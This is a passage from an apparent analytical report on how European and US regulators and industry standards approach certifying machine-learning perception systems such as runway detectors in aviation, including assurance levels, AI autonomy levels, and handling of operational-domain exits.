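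The Act applies these requirements to certified aircraft equipment only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the authorities must take the requirements into account when they write detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Aviation inspectors would therefore check a runway detector against those aviation rules.

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could apply throughout aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that organisations would have to define each AI system's operational domain and ensure that their training, validation and test data represent the conditions in it. The proposal would also require performance indicators, checks for deviations in service, and traceable records.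 It would not allow systems to keep learning in operation.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and exclude any system whose failure could be catastrophic. Applicants would grade each hazard from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact) and combine that grade with the hazard's likelihood to find an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. The site's example is an automated taxiing system graded H3, which would need AL3 and a tested fallback.

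In an existing scale for air traffic systems, AL3 corresponds roughly to DAL C and AL2 to DAL B. If the proposal uses the same scale, it would allow some functions at the equivalent of DAL B, which EASA said in Issue 02 it would not accept at first. Perception functions such as Daedalean's landing guidance, which could contribute to hazardous failures, would then benefit. EASA says only that it is initially limiting how critical AI systems may be.

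### Consultation and what comes next

The FAA, Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the simulator company CAE were in the group that helped EASA develop the proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The consultation was due to end on 10 February 2026, but AVweb reports that comments closed in March. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, but had not issued it by September. Until EASA adopts both proposals, the specifications have no legal force, and a manufacturer cannot be sure how they will fit with the certification rules for its type of aircraft.

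The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI systems even limited operational authority. It also warns in Halldale's article that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its domain, or give invented ones without alerting the user. Daedalean's detector made a similar error when it identified the river as a runway. A rule that only required a written domain would not address this concern, because the pilot also needs to know at the time that the aircraft has left the domain.

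EASA's guidance is moving towards systems with less supervision. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and covers what EASA calls Level 3 AI. EASA's consultation page still labels it "Proposed".

EASA's levels describe how much authority the human user keeps:

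| Level | What the system does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies information or supports decisions | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts, while the user can check every decision | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts, sharing tasks with the user | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None |

A missed domain exit can be more dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2. At Level 2, a pilot who is watching the runway may notice that the guidance is wrong even if the monitor raises no alarm. At Level 3A, the user may be one operator who oversees a fleet of drones and acts only on alerts, so nobody intervenes if the monitor misses the exit. In the illustrative risk budget, total risk rises about eightfold if every missed exit is hazardous. A Level 3 system would therefore need a much better monitor, or a network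 that still performs well outside its domain.

### The industry standard: ED-324 / ARP6983

Regulators usually leave technical methods to industry standards. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing one for machine learning, ED-324 / ARP6983. Using such a standard is voluntary, but it becomes an established route to approval once regulators recognise it as an acceptable way to show compliance, as they have with DO-178C for software.

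SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue covers only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen. Developers still start with the usual assessment of the effects of each failure, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for an assurance level above C. This limit would exclude the level A runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, but it would allow Avidyne and Daedalean's PilotEye, which is planned for level C.

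Under the committee's approach, the new process takes over from ordinary system development at the ML constituent. System engineers set requirements for the constituent's performance and data, which the developers must meet. The deployed model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network that misplaces some runways can still be correct if its requirement allows a stated error rate. For example, if the requirement allows one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, a model that misses no more than that is correct. The hard part is then showing that the rate holds throughout the operational design domain.

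The standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, and then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting report on use cases has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without its worked examples. A report on reinforcement learning is also due in June 2027, which suggests that the standard's first issue will still leave that technique out.

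The draft excludes human factors and information security, for which EUROCAE is preparing separate reports. Both affect domain exits, since a pilot may be unable to take over when an alarm sounds at 300 feet, and an attacker may be able to falsify the satellite position that a monitor relies on.

### The FAA's roadmap and existing rules

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a work plan and contains no objectives for applicants to comply with. The agency intends to work within the existing safety system, start with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation and needs a different kind of assurance.

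The FAA has since continued its technical work with others, inviting the standards committee to present its draft in August 2025, taking part in EASA's rulemaking group, and sponsoring the GE-led research on Overarching Properties. A company seeking approval in the United States must still rely mainly on the general rules for aircraft systems and agree with the FAA on how they apply to a neural network.

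Existing rules give some legal force to an operational design domain. The FAA can approve operating limitations as part of an aircraft's flight manual, and federal rules require pilots to comply with them. If the manual says that crews may use a runway detector only in daylight, using it at night is a violation. Pilots can comply only with limits on conditions they can recognise, so the equipment would have to enforce a limit on image contrast.

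### Reaching level C with existing standards

Applicants may not have to wait for a new standard. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues describe a system that uses neural networks to find and read airport signs, and show how it could meet level C under existing standards. The team had previously designed a version for level D.

At level D, developers test the software against its high-level requirements, such as "read the sign correctly". At level C, DO-178C adds objectives for detailed low-level requirements and source code, and requires tests that run every statement in the program. A trained network has no detailed design that a person wrote, so the objectives for low-level requirements are hard to meet. The statement tests are nearly meaningless because one image runs nearly all of the network's code.

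Dmitriev and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using an architecture with two different, redundant networks. Under ARP4754, the aviation industry's standard for developing systems, two sufficiently independent level D parts can together support a level C function, because a development mistake in one should not also appear in the other. The team also adds data management practices designed for machine learning.

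In this argument, the requirements state the domain. For example, a requirement might be "the system shall read signs up to 50 metres away in daylight". Testers can check the system against this requirement, which also determines which images the developers need. If it didn't mention daylight, the developers would also have to show that the system worked at night.

The scheme depends on how independent the networks are. If each misreads one sign in 100 and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one sign in 10,000, and the system can withhold its answer whenever they disagree. But if a tenth of each network's errors come from a shared cause, such as glare on the sign, both are wrong on about one sign in 900, or about eleven times as often. Using different network designs does little to reduce these shared errors if both networks were trained on the same images.

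The study shows that an applicant can build a coherent level C argument without a new standard. However, it is a research case study, so regulators do not have to accept its reasoning for a product. Its strategy also becomes harder at higher levels. Two parts that together support a level B function would each need to meet level C, which includes the objectives that do not suit neural networks.

### What has been approved?

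As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a certified system that relies on learned perception on a crewed aircraft. The closest candidate has been traffic detection. EASA said a traffic-detection system might be certified in early 2026, but there seems to have been no public announcement of a certificate for PilotEye or any other product.

Most of the systems nearest to use do work other than perception. In September 2026 EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for an "AI Olympics". Of the three that AVweb describes, one helps crews organise information for a decision, one analyses safety reports, and one supports engineers who prepare certification documents. The same month, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that it expected early uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

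Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says in Halldale's article that, for more independent systems, EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and Level 3B approvals only in 2050. Given how quickly AI is improving, a shortage of accepted evidence is more likely to delay approvals than limits in what the networks can do.

Delivery drones such as Amazon's MK30 already use perception systems to avoid obstacles. Regulators generally approve these flights based on the whole operation, including the drone's weight and the people below. Approval does not mean a learned detector has met level C.

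### After the aircraft leaves the domain

The documents differ most in what they require after a system leaves its operational design domain. The table includes ASTM's standard on run-time assurance for comparison because it deals with recovery most directly.

| Document | Legal standing | What it asks for around a domain exit | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Guidance, binding on a product through a special condition | Scenarios for degraded operation, and monitoring and recording of inputs, outputs and confidence | The monitoring objectives set no limit on missed exits or on delay |
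| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Detection of deviations, and users who understand the limits and can intervene safely | Application to each part of aviation, in the second proposal |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Requirements for the ML constituent, set at system level | Human factors, including the pilot's takeover |
| FAA general rules | Binding | Failures rare enough for their severity, and compliance with the flight manual | Methods specific to learned functions |
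| ASTM run-time assurance standard | Voluntary standard | A monitor and a recovery function wherever the unproven function may operate | How to monitor perception |

Applicants also have to consider the separate parts of EASA's Issue 02 on failure management and additional risk mitigation. But a monitor that caught only half of all domain exits could meet EXP-05, because the system would have "the ability to monitor" its inputs. Whether that detection rate is good enough depends on the safety assessment, from which the applicant has to derive a permitted miss rate, as in the risk budget.

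None of the objectives in the table sets a maximum delay for an alarm either, because the acceptable delay depends on the aircraft and the fallback.

EASA advises other regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones, adding that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". This applies to any fallback that relies on a person. For a runway detector, the applicant could address it with simulator trials in which haze or glare takes the detector outside its operational design domain, every related alert sounds, and pilots who do not expect a failure have to go around from the lowest height at which the function may operate.
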